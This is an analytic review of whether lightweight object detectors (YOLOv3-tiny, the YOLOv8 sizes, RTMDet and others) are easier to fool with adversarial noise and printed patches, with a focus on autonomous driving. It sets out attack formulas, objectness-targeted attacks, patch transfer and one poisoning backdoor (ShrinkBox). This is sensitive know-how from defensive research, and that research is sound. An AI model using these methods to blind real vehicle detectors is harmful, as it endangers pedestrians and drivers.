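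YOLOv3 has seven times as many parameters as YOLOv3-tiny. If both fitted the same training data equally closely, the theorem's minimum would be about 2.7 times higher for the tiny version. But this is only a minimum, and a large network can be far less smooth than the theorem allows. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that random-features models, a simplified kind of network, stay fragile however large they are.

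It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to YOLOv3-tiny, because it covers only networks that fit their training data below the noise level, and a detector that scores 33 mAP may be too small to do so. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early, once the error reaches the noise level, could also remove the need for a large network. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, does not remove that need unless the large network is exponentially large.

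Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs but proves weaker bounds. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the result from squared error to common classification losses. Peter's own extensions cover networks with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. The theorem still measures a perturbation by its straight-line length, whereas most attack research uses the largest change to any pixel. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for that measure.

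"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" gives "highly speculative" estimates of how many parameters a network needs to be robust on real tasks. For MNIST the estimate is 1–10 million. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the estimate is 10–100 billion, at least ten times the size of the largest networks that had been robustly trained on it. If detection needed anywhere near that many, YOLOv3, with 62 million parameters, would be almost as inadequate as YOLOv3-tiny. Detectors usually train on fewer pictures, though, which lowers the requirement.

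### Confidence to spare

Another possible reason is that small detectors are less accurate, so more of their correct detections may lie just above the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, an attacker has to lower the confidence by 0.47 to hide a pedestrian detected at 0.72, but by only 0.05 for one detected at 0.30. This hypothesis is plausible but not established, and a larger network's wider margin only helps if the network is not also more sensitive to the attack.

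A linear detector makes this easy to see. Suppose it computes a raw score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from the pixel values $x$ and reports an object when $s$ is above zero. For a detected object, the margin $m$ is the score itself. As with the linear unit that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, changing every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The object disappears at

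$$\varepsilon = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}$$

For example, a small detector with $m = 0.4$ and $\|w\|_1 = 40$ and a large one with $m = 1.2$ and $\|w\|_1 = 120$ would both lose the object at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image's pixel values. YOLOv3 converts raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1, which would turn these margins into 0.60 and 0.77 and make the large detector look safer than it is. Multiplying the small detector's $w$ and $b$ by three would give it the same $m$ and $\|w\|_1$ as the large one. All its scores would move further from the threshold, but no image would become harder to attack.

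Real networks are not linear, and their sensitivity varies from image to image, but the same reasoning gives a limit. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that an attack can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon L$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss within the permitted range. We therefore can't tell whether a small or a large detector is easier to fool from their confidence alone, because the slopes matter just as much.

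### Segmentation networks from 1.5 to 513 MB

The best-known counter-example comes from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in a picture as road, car or another class. Segmentation is closer to detection than classification is, because the network has to give an answer for each part of the scene. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) compared networks on 500 street pictures from Cityscapes, a driving dataset. The parameters take up 1.5 MB in E-Net, 30.1 MB in ICNet and 512.6 MB in Dilated-Net. At four bytes per parameter, E-Net has about 0.4 million parameters and Dilated-Net about 128 million. All the networks had ordinary training.

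Arnab and colleagues compared how much of its clean accuracy each network retained under attack. The two lightweight networks were often about as robust as Dilated-Net. Dilated-Net did better only against one-step attacks with $\varepsilon$ of at least 4 pixel levels, where people can begin to see the perturbation. This exception matters because, although iterated attacks are usually stronger, the one-step attacks did more damage on Cityscapes at large $\varepsilon$.

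These networks also differ in design. E-Net and ICNet rely heavily on residual connections, shortcuts that YOLOv3 also uses, while Dilated-Net builds on VGG, a plain chain of layers. Arnab and colleagues found that two other segmentation designs became more robust when a backbone with residual connections replaced VGG, so Dilated-Net might have been clearly more robust than E-Net if both had used residual connections. However, adding parameters to Dilated-Net through an extra module raised its accuracy on clean images but made it slightly less robust.

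The same problem affects any comparison of YOLOv3 with YOLOv3-tiny, which lacks these shortcuts. If the shortcuts make detectors more robust too, YOLOv3-tiny could be easier to fool for a reason that has little to do with its number of parameters.

### Classifiers of different sizes after ordinary training

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether network size affects robustness under ordinary training, partly because a network can look robust when the attack has simply failed. PGD can fail if its step size is wrong or if the gradient gives it no useful direction. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out such failures. They trained each network design in ten sizes, from too small to fit the training data to much larger than necessary. They then attacked the networks with PGD and AutoAttack, a set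 of four attacks, and used a tool that checks for known attack failures.

The larger networks were more robust, and the tool found no failure that could explain the difference. But at each perturbation budget, Gupta and colleagues measured the total error rate, which includes the mistakes a network makes without an attack. Part of the larger networks' advantage may therefore come from higher clean accuracy.

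*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion. Wider versions of a seven-layer network were more resistant to simple gradient attacks but not to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label. AutoAttack's loss function comes from Carlini and Wagner, so Gupta and colleagues' experiment partly overlaps with the 2019 one and makes its result less convincing. However, the two experiments used different networks, and searching for the smallest change is a different test from attacking with a fixed budget.

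Attacks can also be so strong that size makes no visible difference. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of one transformer family, the largest with 300 million parameters, on finding matching pictures in a collection of photographs. Without a defence, every attack pushed all three below 1.6% mAP, which here measures the quality of the search results. Scores this close to zero can't show whether one size was slightly more robust.

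The researchers then reduced each colour value to a few levels before the image entered the network. Against the strongest attack, the smallest network recovered to 72.0% and the largest to 88.9%. Both figures are probably too optimistic because the attacker did not know about this defence. Still, the larger networks benefited more from the defence, although they were just as vulnerable without it.

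A broader comparison found a steady benefit from size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to the results of many vision models, in which $x$ is the number of parameters:

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} x$$

The average attack success rate falls by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in network size. The average covers random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, and two standard collections of altered or unusual images. None of these is a gradient attack like PGD, so the trend mostly describes how well networks cope with disturbances that weren't tailored to them. The models also differed in design and training, so it is hard to attribute the trend to size alone.

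*NIC-RobustBench* (2025) found the opposite trend in neural networks that compress images, with a correlation of 0.72 between a network's size and the average effect of attacks on it. The researchers attribute this to smaller compression networks blurring the picture, which erases part of the perturbation. A detector doesn't reproduce its input, so there is little reason to expect the same result for small detectors.

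### Wider networks and adversarial training

To study how a network's width affects adversarial training, Wu and colleagues trained a 34-layer classifier in three widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In their training method, a setting $\lambda$ controls how much weight is given to keeping predictions the same under attack. Other researchers had often chosen $\lambda$ on a small network and reused it for large ones.

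In the table, stability is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not that class is correct. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Width | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stability | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 63% |
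| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% | 64% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 64% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 48.0% | 71.9% | 65% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% | 68% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 69% |

When all three networks used the same $\lambda$, the wider ones were less stable, and the widest did no better under attack than the middle one. When each used the best $\lambda$ for its width, the widest did best under attack. It beat the narrowest by 8.4 points both under attack and on clean images, and all three were equally stable, so its advantage came largely from recognising more images even without an attack.

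Wu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on a network's slope that grows with the square root of its width, provided the parameters stay close to their random starting values. This is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which limits how smooth a network of a given size can be if it fits its data. A large network can be smooth, but training may have to enforce smoothness more strongly.

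Extra size can even make a network less robust. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) analysed two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random weights. They proved that after adversarial training, having far too many parameters can lower performance on new attacked inputs. Their model is much simpler than a detector, so the result is a reason not to assume that bigger is always better, but it doesn't predict how YOLO would behave.

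### How small can a robust classifier be?

Pruning a network, which means removing some of its parameters, is one way to test whether size affects robustness. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle and Samsinger (2021) tried several pruning methods, network designs and attack strengths, and found "sweet spots" where a pruned network was both small and comparatively robust. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reviews experiments in which pruning helped robustness and others in which it hurt. Networks did worse without retraining after pruning. The studies with favourable results used more data, but they did not report results for the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

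*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed pruning methods designed to preserve robustness and found that earlier evaluations made them hard to compare fairly. But a detector like YOLOv3-tiny is designed and trained as a small network rather than pruned from a larger one. Training a small network from the start failed in Ye and colleagues' experiment with adversarial training.

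The most detailed measurements of size and adversarial training come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. For ideal training images, one of their formulas for the loss is

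$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A smaller network raises the first term, and more training images can lower the second to make up for it.

More training can compensate for a network's smaller size, and the first reductions in size require little extra computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a network half the most efficient size for a given amount of computation needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, also classified 71.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, about one point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. Earlier researchers had made their networks larger than necessary and trained them on too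 few images.

However, no amount of data can make up for a network so small that the first term alone exceeds the reducible part of the target loss. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a similar effect in networks whose design limits their Lipschitz constant to 1. More data improved their guaranteed robustness, but the gains eventually diminished when network size was fixed.

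Size alone does not solve the problem either. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90% however much compute is used for training. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

These figures are hard to apply to a lightweight detector. Bartoldson and colleagues' smallest classifier had 6 million parameters to sort CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. YOLOv3-tiny has 8.8 million, but its input has 169 times as many pixels, and it must locate and classify objects from 80 classes. YOLOv3-tiny is therefore the smaller network for its task, and may already be too small for extra training data to compensate.

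## Are small detectors easier to fool with pixel-level noise?

Within a detector family, the smallest model usually loses the largest share of its accuracy when all sizes are tested on the same noisy images. The clearest evidence comes from YOLOv8, whose nano model kept 12–24% of its accuracy under attacks prepared on other detectors, while its extra-large model kept 35–45%. The trend is weak or reversed in some other families. An attacker with full access to the network can also reduce the accuracy of every size of YOLOv8 to nearly zero.

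The best-known comparison of YOLOv3 with YOLOv3-tiny points the same way, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

### YOLOv3 against YOLOv3-tiny

Canady, Zhou and colleagues at Vanderbilt University (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, trained both networks from scratch on PASCAL VOC and tested them on 416 by 416 pixel images. They used TOG, the attack by Chow and colleagues, to make the networks miss real objects, detect nonexistent ones, mislabel objects or, in an untargeted version, make any kind of error. The perturbation budgets were 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, the largest of which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to about an eighth of its full range.

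All four attacks severely reduced YOLOv3-tiny's accuracy. Attacks prepared on SSD300, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, hurt the tiny network about as much as attacks tailored to YOLO did, but they hurt the full YOLOv3 less than the tailored attacks did. If small detectors are this vulnerable to transferred attacks, an attacker wouldn't need to know which detector a car uses.

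A simpler explanation, though, is that Canady and colleagues probably prepared the "tailored" attacks on the full YOLOv3, since they list YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD300 as targets but not YOLOv3-tiny. In that case, the tiny network was tested only with transferred attacks, which would explain why they all did similar damage to it, while the full network was damaged most by the attack made for its own design. The full network's resistance was not consistent either, because in a later round of tests, attacks prepared on SSD300 were the strongest against every detector.

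Canady and colleagues then tried two kinds of adversarial training. First, they divided the training images into four groups, attacked each group with a different version of TOG, and added the results to the clean images. This raised mAP under attack by up to 17 points for the full YOLOv3 but only 1–2 points for YOLOv3-tiny, and lowered mAP on clean images by 1–3 points. In the second kind, they randomly replaced clean images with attacked ones drawn from all three target detectors and all three budgets. YOLOv3 gained more than 25 points in some cases, but YOLOv3-tiny again gained little.

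The tiny network gained less partly because it had less accuracy to recover. Its clean mAP was only 20–25, compared with about 45 for the full network. But the gap remains relative to clean accuracy, with gains of about 4–10% for the tiny network and up to 38% for the full one. Canady and colleagues suspect that YOLOv3-tiny has too few parameters to benefit from the extra data, which fits the experiments with very small classifiers.

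Both networks' measured gains from retraining are probably too high. The tests used 36 fixed sets of attacked images, one for each combination of three target detectors, four attack goals and three budgets. The retrained networks were tested on the same sets as the ordinary ones, so the attacks did not use the retrained networks' gradients. A real attacker could compute new perturbations for the retrained network and would probably do more damage.

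*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) concluded that earlier work on making detectors robust had given "a false sense of security". Li, Chen and Hu got much better results by starting from backbones that were already adversarially trained, without changing the detectors' structure. The Vanderbilt YOLO networks did not start from such backbones, so YOLOv3-tiny's gain of 1–2 points may reflect the training method more than the limits of a small detector.

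### Did the tiny network get enough training?

Canady and colleagues report training the tiny networks for 100 and 200 iterations and the full ones for 50,000. Taken literally, this means the tiny networks had almost no training. An iteration in Darknet, the software they used, normally processes one batch of images, often 64. At that batch size, 200 iterations would cover 12,800 images, less than one pass through the training set of 16,551.

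The two figures may be in different units. Going through the training set 200 times in batches of 64 takes about 51,700 iterations, which is close to 50,000, and the researchers write that they wanted to train all their models equally long. A detector that had not seen every training image even once would also be unlikely to reach 20 mAP. This is a guess, but it fits the results better than the literal reading.

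Even so, both networks were far less accurate than their designs allow. Chow and colleagues' YOLOv3 scored 83.4 on PASCAL VOC, nearly twice the score of Vanderbilt's YOLOv3. Vanderbilt's YOLOv3-tiny scored only 20–25, though the same design scores 33.1 on COCO, which has four times as many classes.

All the tests used a confidence threshold of 0.5, which may have contributed. Researchers usually compute mAP with a very low threshold so that uncertain detections count too. A threshold of 0.5 discards these, which lowers a small detector's mAP more if it is less confident. It also makes detections easier to erase, because an attack only has to push their confidence below 0.5.

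The experiment therefore shows that one weakly trained YOLOv3-tiny did badly under attack and gained little from adversarial training. We can't tell from it how much of this was due to the model's size.

### Simulated camera shake

Canady and colleagues at Vanderbilt also tested the detectors on images with simulated straight, radial and rotational blur of different strengths. The blur imitates the effect of Poltergeist, an attack that aims sound at a camera's motion sensors. The sensors register movement that isn't there, and the camera blurs the picture by trying to compensate. The table shows each detector's mAP with ordinary training and with the group's second kind of adversarial training.

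| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny, every setting | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, best setting | 14.3 | 28.6 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, average | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Faster R-CNN with MobileNet, average | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Faster R-CNN with MobileNet and smaller images, average | 6.0 | 8.1 |

The YOLOv3 figures are best results and the Faster R-CNN figures are averages, so they don't show which of the two handles blur better. YOLOv3-tiny detected nothing in any setting. Its low clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because the full YOLOv3 kept about 32% of its clean mAP at best, and the same share would have left YOLOv3-tiny with 6–8 points.

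The high confidence threshold may explain some of the collapse, because a blurred object may still produce a weak detection that the threshold removes. Not all lighter networks collapsed. Faster R-CNN did almost as well with MobileNet as with the much heavier ResNet-50.

A more recent comparison, *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), found a similar tendency with ordinary image distortions. Models with few parameters were the least robust and larger ones did best, while the YOLO version made little difference. Neither blur nor ordinary distortion is tailored to a particular network, so these results don't show how small detectors respond to an optimised perturbation.

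### Five sizes of YOLOv8

YOLOv8 allows a cleaner test because its five sizes, from nano to extra-large, share one design. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, attacked all five and measured how much they had to change an image to fool each one. Their attack repeats the step

$$I_{i+1} = I_i + \lambda \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_i} \cdot M(I_i)$$

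where $I_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $L$ is the detector's loss and $\lambda$ is the step size. The mask $M$ is zero outside the boxes that the detector currently reports, so only pixels inside a box change. Unlike PGD, the attack has no fixed limit per pixel. It stops when the detector reports no more objects, or when the distortion or the success rate reaches a chosen target.

Pham and colleagues found that the nano model was the easiest to fool and needed the least distortion, while the extra-large model was the hardest to fool. The number of attack steps rose roughly in proportion to model size. They tested the models on a subset of COCO images but did not say how many.

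The exact distortion figures are for one picture, of a bear. They are correlations between the original and the attacked image, where 1 means no change apart from brightness and contrast. The correlations were 0.9996 for the nano model, 0.9962 for small, 0.9925 for medium, 0.9580 for large and 0.9436 for extra-large.

These numbers look closer together than they are. Suppose the noise is unrelated to the picture and has $r$ times its contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel values. The correlation is then

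$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

which barely falls while $r$ is small. Solving for $r$ gives noise with about 3% of the picture's contrast for nano, 9% for small, 12% for medium, 30% for large and 35% for extra-large. The noise that fooled the largest model was thus about 12 times as strong as the noise that fooled the smallest, and Pham and colleagues found it more visible to people.

A result from a single picture can easily mislead. In another example from the same paper, hiding all the objects took about 90 steps in a picture where no boxes overlapped and about 580 in one where an orange overlapped a person. The number of steps also depends on the size of the gradient, so a network with small gradients takes more steps even if it doesn't need more distortion.

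The size comparison also used a high confidence threshold of 0.75, which disadvantages the nano model if its confidence scores are lower than the extra-large model's.

### The same noisy images for every size

Pham and colleagues also prepared attacks on one detector and tested the others on the resulting images. This tests the effect of size more fairly because every YOLOv8 model faces the same noise. The table gives the mAP on the COCO validation set with a confidence threshold of 0.5. The percentages, calculated from those scores, show how much accuracy remained. RetinaNet is an older single-stage detector, and Swin-T uses a transformer.

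| Attack prepared on | Nano | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.0 | 33.3 | 37.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9 (15%) | 7.0 (21%) | 10.5 (28%) | 13.1 (34%) | 14.0 (35%) |
| RetinaNet | 6.0 (24%) | 10.0 (30%) | 14.2 (38%) | 17.0 (44%) | 18.0 (45%) |
| Swin-T | 3.0 (12%) | 5.8 (18%) | 9.5 (26%) | 12.4 (32%) | 14.5 (36%) |
| The target itself | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

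Retained accuracy rises with every step up in size, whichever of the three other detectors was used to prepare the attack. The order is the same on PASCAL VOC, where images prepared on Faster R-CNN left the nano model with 11% of its clean mAP and the extra-large model with 31%. The small models' lower clean accuracy can't explain this, because each percentage is relative to the model's own clean mAP.

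The attack may exaggerate the trend. It adds noise only inside boxes that its surrogate, Faster R-CNN, predicts, so any object the surrogate misses stays clean. The extra-large YOLOv8 will find some of these clean objects and the nano model will miss many of them, which raises the large model's score even if it resists noise no better. The threshold of 0.5 may also lower the smaller models' scores more. Still, the trend is consistent enough that part of it is probably real.

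Size made little difference against an attacker with full access. All five models fell below 0.1 mAP, as the last row of the table shows. Larger networks took more effort to attack and required more visible noise, but the attack eventually succeeded because it had no fixed budget.

Noise prepared on the extra-large model was very effective against the smaller models and left the nano model with 1.4 mAP, while noise prepared on the nano model left the extra-large one with 29.5 mAP. Pham and colleagues attribute this to larger models producing perturbations that affect features many detectors share. But the attack also added more noise to images when it was prepared on larger models, and probably covered more objects, so the amount of noise may explain part of the difference.

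On PASCAL VOC, the difference nearly vanished. Noise prepared on the nano model cut the extra-large model's mAP from 64 to 1.25. Pham and colleagues don't explain why the same pair of models behaved differently on the two datasets. It would be unwise to assume that a large detector is safe from noise prepared on a small one.

Keeping the exact network secret protects a manufacturer only a little, because attacks prepared on a freely available large YOLOv8 work well on the smaller versions that fit in a car.

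### Attacking the objectness score

Size may matter less than which part of the output an attacker targets. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) attacked YOLOv4, which has the same kinds of output as YOLOv3, by raising the loss for objectness, box position or class separately, and compared the damage. They used images from KITTI, a driving dataset, with cars, cyclists and pedestrians as the classes, and from a subset of COCO covering eight traffic-related classes.

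The table shows the mAP points lost with a budget of 8/255. The clean mAP was 80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on the COCO traffic images.

| Output attacked | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, 10-step PGD | COCO traffic, 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box position | 10.4 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Class | 9.7 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Objectness | 27.3 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| All three together | 22.0 | 55.5 | 46.9 |

Attacking objectness alone did slightly more damage than attacking objectness, position and class together. Even with a budget of 2/255, less than 1% of the colour range, PGD lowered the score on KITTI by 42.6 points. Extra steps hardly strengthened the attacks on position and class but doubled the damage from the attack on objectness.

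The loss function helps explain this. If $\hat{C}$ is the predicted objectness, a candidate that should contain an object adds $-\log \hat{C}$ to the objectness loss, and one that should be empty adds $-\lambda \log(1-\hat{C})$, where $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Every candidate therefore adds a term that the attacker can try to increase. The position and class losses count only candidates that match a real object, which are a tiny minority in a street scene.

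Most candidate boxes should be empty, so raising the objectness loss tends to produce detections where there is nothing. The attack on objectness created many such false detections in Choi and Tian's example pictures.

Choi and Tian also point to the directions of the gradients. They plotted many attacked versions of one KITTI image in two dimensions. The attacks on position and class formed separate groups, and the attacks on objectness partly overlapped with both. They concluded that a change that harms objectness is more likely to harm the other two outputs. Such plots can distort distances, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

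They then used these attacks for adversarial training, with FGSM at a budget of 4/255. Against a PGD attack on objectness with the same budget, YOLOv4 with standard training scored 28.4 mAP on KITTI. Adversarial training raised this to 39.3 with class attacks and to 49.4 with objectness attacks.

On the COCO traffic images, the choice of attack made much less difference. The best method, which picked the most damaging of the three attacks for each training image, scored 34.8, while training on position attacks alone scored 33.2 and ordinary training scored 22.2. Choi and Tian don't give the retrained detectors' clean mAP, so it is unclear how much the retraining reduced accuracy on unattacked images. They also tested only one size of YOLOv4.

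YOLOv8 and many newer detectors have no objectness score to attack, but Pham and colleagues still brought every size of YOLOv8 close to zero mAP. The weakness has probably moved to the class scores, which in these detectors also have to indicate whether there is any object at all. An empty candidate should have low scores for every class, so an attack on the class scores can do what the attack on objectness does in YOLOv4.

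This doesn't prove that removing the score has no effect, because YOLOv8 differs from YOLOv4 in many other ways and the two attacks used different limits. A proper test would be to train the same detector with and without the score and attack both versions under the same limits.

### Other detector families

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same attacks on detectors of many designs, including several families with more than one size. They limited every pixel change to 10/255 and used pretrained models from one software library. For most comparisons they used EBAD, which can build one attack using several surrogate models at once.

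One test on 500 COCO images compared the standard YOLOv3 with a lighter version that uses MobileNet as its backbone. With full access to the target detector, the EBAD attack cut the lighter version's mAP by 43% and the standard version's by 23%. The order reversed when the attack was prepared on other detectors, called surrogates. Across the five surrogates outside the YOLO family, mAP fell by an average of 3.8% for the lighter version and 4.9% for the standard one, a small difference for so few images.

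MobileNet differs from Darknet-53 in design as well as size, which may explain both results. An attack computed from MobileNet's own gradients can exploit its particular weaknesses, while attacks made on networks with heavier backbones may rely on features that MobileNet uses less. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of attack doesn't predict robustness to the other.

RTMDet is a better test of size because its versions share a design. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that four of them lost on 5,000 COCO images. None of the four served as a surrogate.

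| Images | Tiny | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 8.5 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| EBAD, four surrogates | 12.3 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| EBAD, four surrogates: small objects only | 16.7 | 22.5 | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| EBAD, four surrogates: large objects only | 12.9 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

Random noise affected all four sizes about equally. Under attacks from four surrogates, the tiny version lost slightly more overall than the extra-large one, but the gap was far smaller than in YOLOv8. Under attacks from two surrogates, the medium version did worst.

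The effect of model size depends on the size of the objects. The tiny version lost the most accuracy on large objects and the least on small ones, those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels. One likely reason is that the tiny version finds few small objects even in clean images, and those are the easiest to see. The larger versions also detect faint, difficult objects, which a little noise can hide.

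This matters for driving because distant pedestrians count as small objects. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a person 50 m ahead can already fall slightly below the size limit for that category. Under attack, a tiny detector may keep a larger share of its accuracy on such objects than a large detector does and still miss more of them.

In FCOS, another single-stage detector, the heavier backbones lost more accuracy. Attacks from two surrogate models cut its mAP by 11.8% with ResNet-50, 14.7% with the deeper ResNet-101 and 13.8% with a still more complex backbone. One surrogate, a Faster R-CNN, also uses ResNet-50, so the FCOS with that backbone might have been expected to lose the most.

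By contrast, the smaller versions of GLIP and Grounding DINO, two detectors that learn from both images and text, were hurt more than the larger ones. The same attack reduced GLIP's performance by 7.1% with a small backbone and 4.3% with a large one, and Grounding DINO's by 5.8% and 4.1%. But even the smaller versions are large for use in a car, and versions of different sizes are often trained on different data.

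Absolute scores are even harder to compare between laboratories. Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack left their YOLOv3 with 0.3 mAP on PASCAL VOC. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for other software and ran it for ten steps, which lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO only from 52.8 to 32.1, despite a slightly larger noise budget. The datasets and trained networks differed, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that their version may not match the original. Comparing a small detector's score from one paper with a large detector's from another could therefore introduce an error far larger than any effect of size.

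*Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2025) avoided this problem by testing YOLO versions from YOLOv3 to YOLO11 in a single experiment, with every available size of most of them. It used 5,000 COCO images and FGSM and PGD attacks prepared without access to the target's internals. Each network faced the same five noise limits, from about 2.5/255 to 25/255. The large versions of YOLOX, a 2021 design, kept the highest accuracy. This result favours larger models, but a detector's accuracy under attack also depends on its accuracy before the attack.

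The PGD attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Its step size was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least as large as every budget tested. At the smallest budget, each step was ten times the permitted change, so the attack kept overshooting and returning to the limit. It could not make the small corrections that normally give PGD its advantage over FGSM. The detectors might rank differently under a better-tuned attack.

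Larger detectors can also be more vulnerable if the attack happens before the detector is installed in the car. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with some of the training images so that the network learns a hidden flaw. In tests on three sizes each of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, the larger models were the easiest to attack, and their accuracy on clean images changed too little to reveal the flaw. A network with more capacity may learn everything more readily, including the flaw.

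## Are small detectors easier to fool with printed patches?

Small detectors are usually easier to fool with adversarial patches than larger versions of the same design. On driving images, patches hid pedestrians from YOLOv3-tiny and YOLOv4-tiny more often than from the full-size YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, whichever detector the researchers used to make the patch. But a recent nano model can withstand a patch better than a somewhat larger model from an older generation.

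Nearly all of this evidence comes from patches that researchers pasted into images with software. Some researchers have also filmed printed patches, but they tested too few detectors to compare small ones with large ones.

### What a patch has to survive

A printed patch is one fixed pattern that has to work in every frame. To hide a person, the attacker looks for a pattern $p$ that solves, in general terms,

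$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i \, c_i\big(A(x, p, t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture of a person, $A$ pastes the patch onto the person, and $t$ is a random change in the patch's size, angle or brightness. The confidence of the $i$-th candidate box is $c_i$. The formula uses the highest confidence because one box above the detection threshold is enough to detect the person. If three candidates have confidences of 0.72, 0.40 and 0.30 and the threshold is 0.25, the patch has to lower all three below 0.25.

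The average over $t$ matters because a patch looks different in every frame. Suppose a pedestrian wears a patch the size of an A4 sheet, 21 cm wide, and a camera with a 60-degree field of view takes 1,280-pixel-wide images. The patch is about 58 pixels wide at 4 m and 12 pixels wide at 20 m. If the detector shrinks the image to a width of 416 pixels, these widths become about 19 and 4 pixels, and 4 is too few to show much of a pattern. A flat patch also looks half as wide when it is turned 60 degrees away from the camera.

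In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed printed patches under traffic lights to make a detector read red as green. With a mobile traffic light, a patch 45 cm wide stopped working as the camera moved away, while patches of 60 and 75 cm worked about equally well at every distance. On a test track with an automated car, the patches barely lowered the detector's confidence under a bright sky, and under an overcast sky they only sometimes made the detector read red as green. One version of the attack worked in digital images, but its printed patch hid the red light from the detector without making it detect a green one.

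A patch also covers part of the object, which makes detection harder even if the pattern is meaningless. To separate this effect from that of the pattern, researchers compare the optimised patch with a random or plain one of the same size.

### 280 patches and 28 detectors

In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested how well patches transfer between detectors of many sizes. They made ten patches using each of 28 detectors, then tried every patch on every detector. The detectors came from the YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO-NAS families and from RT-DETR, a real-time detector that uses a transformer. Each patch was meant to hide people and always covered the same part of the person.

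This design can show which detector size makes the better surrogate and which is more vulnerable to attack, two questions that are easy to confuse.

In Bayer and colleagues' experiment, patches made on larger networks usually transferred better to other detectors than patches made on smaller networks from the same family. Patches from YOLOv8's nano and small models were among the weakest, and those from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best. Pham and colleagues had found the same tendency with pixel-level noise, but their attack added more noise when prepared on a larger model. Bayer and colleagues used the same size and position for every patch, so the amount of change to the image can't explain the difference they found.

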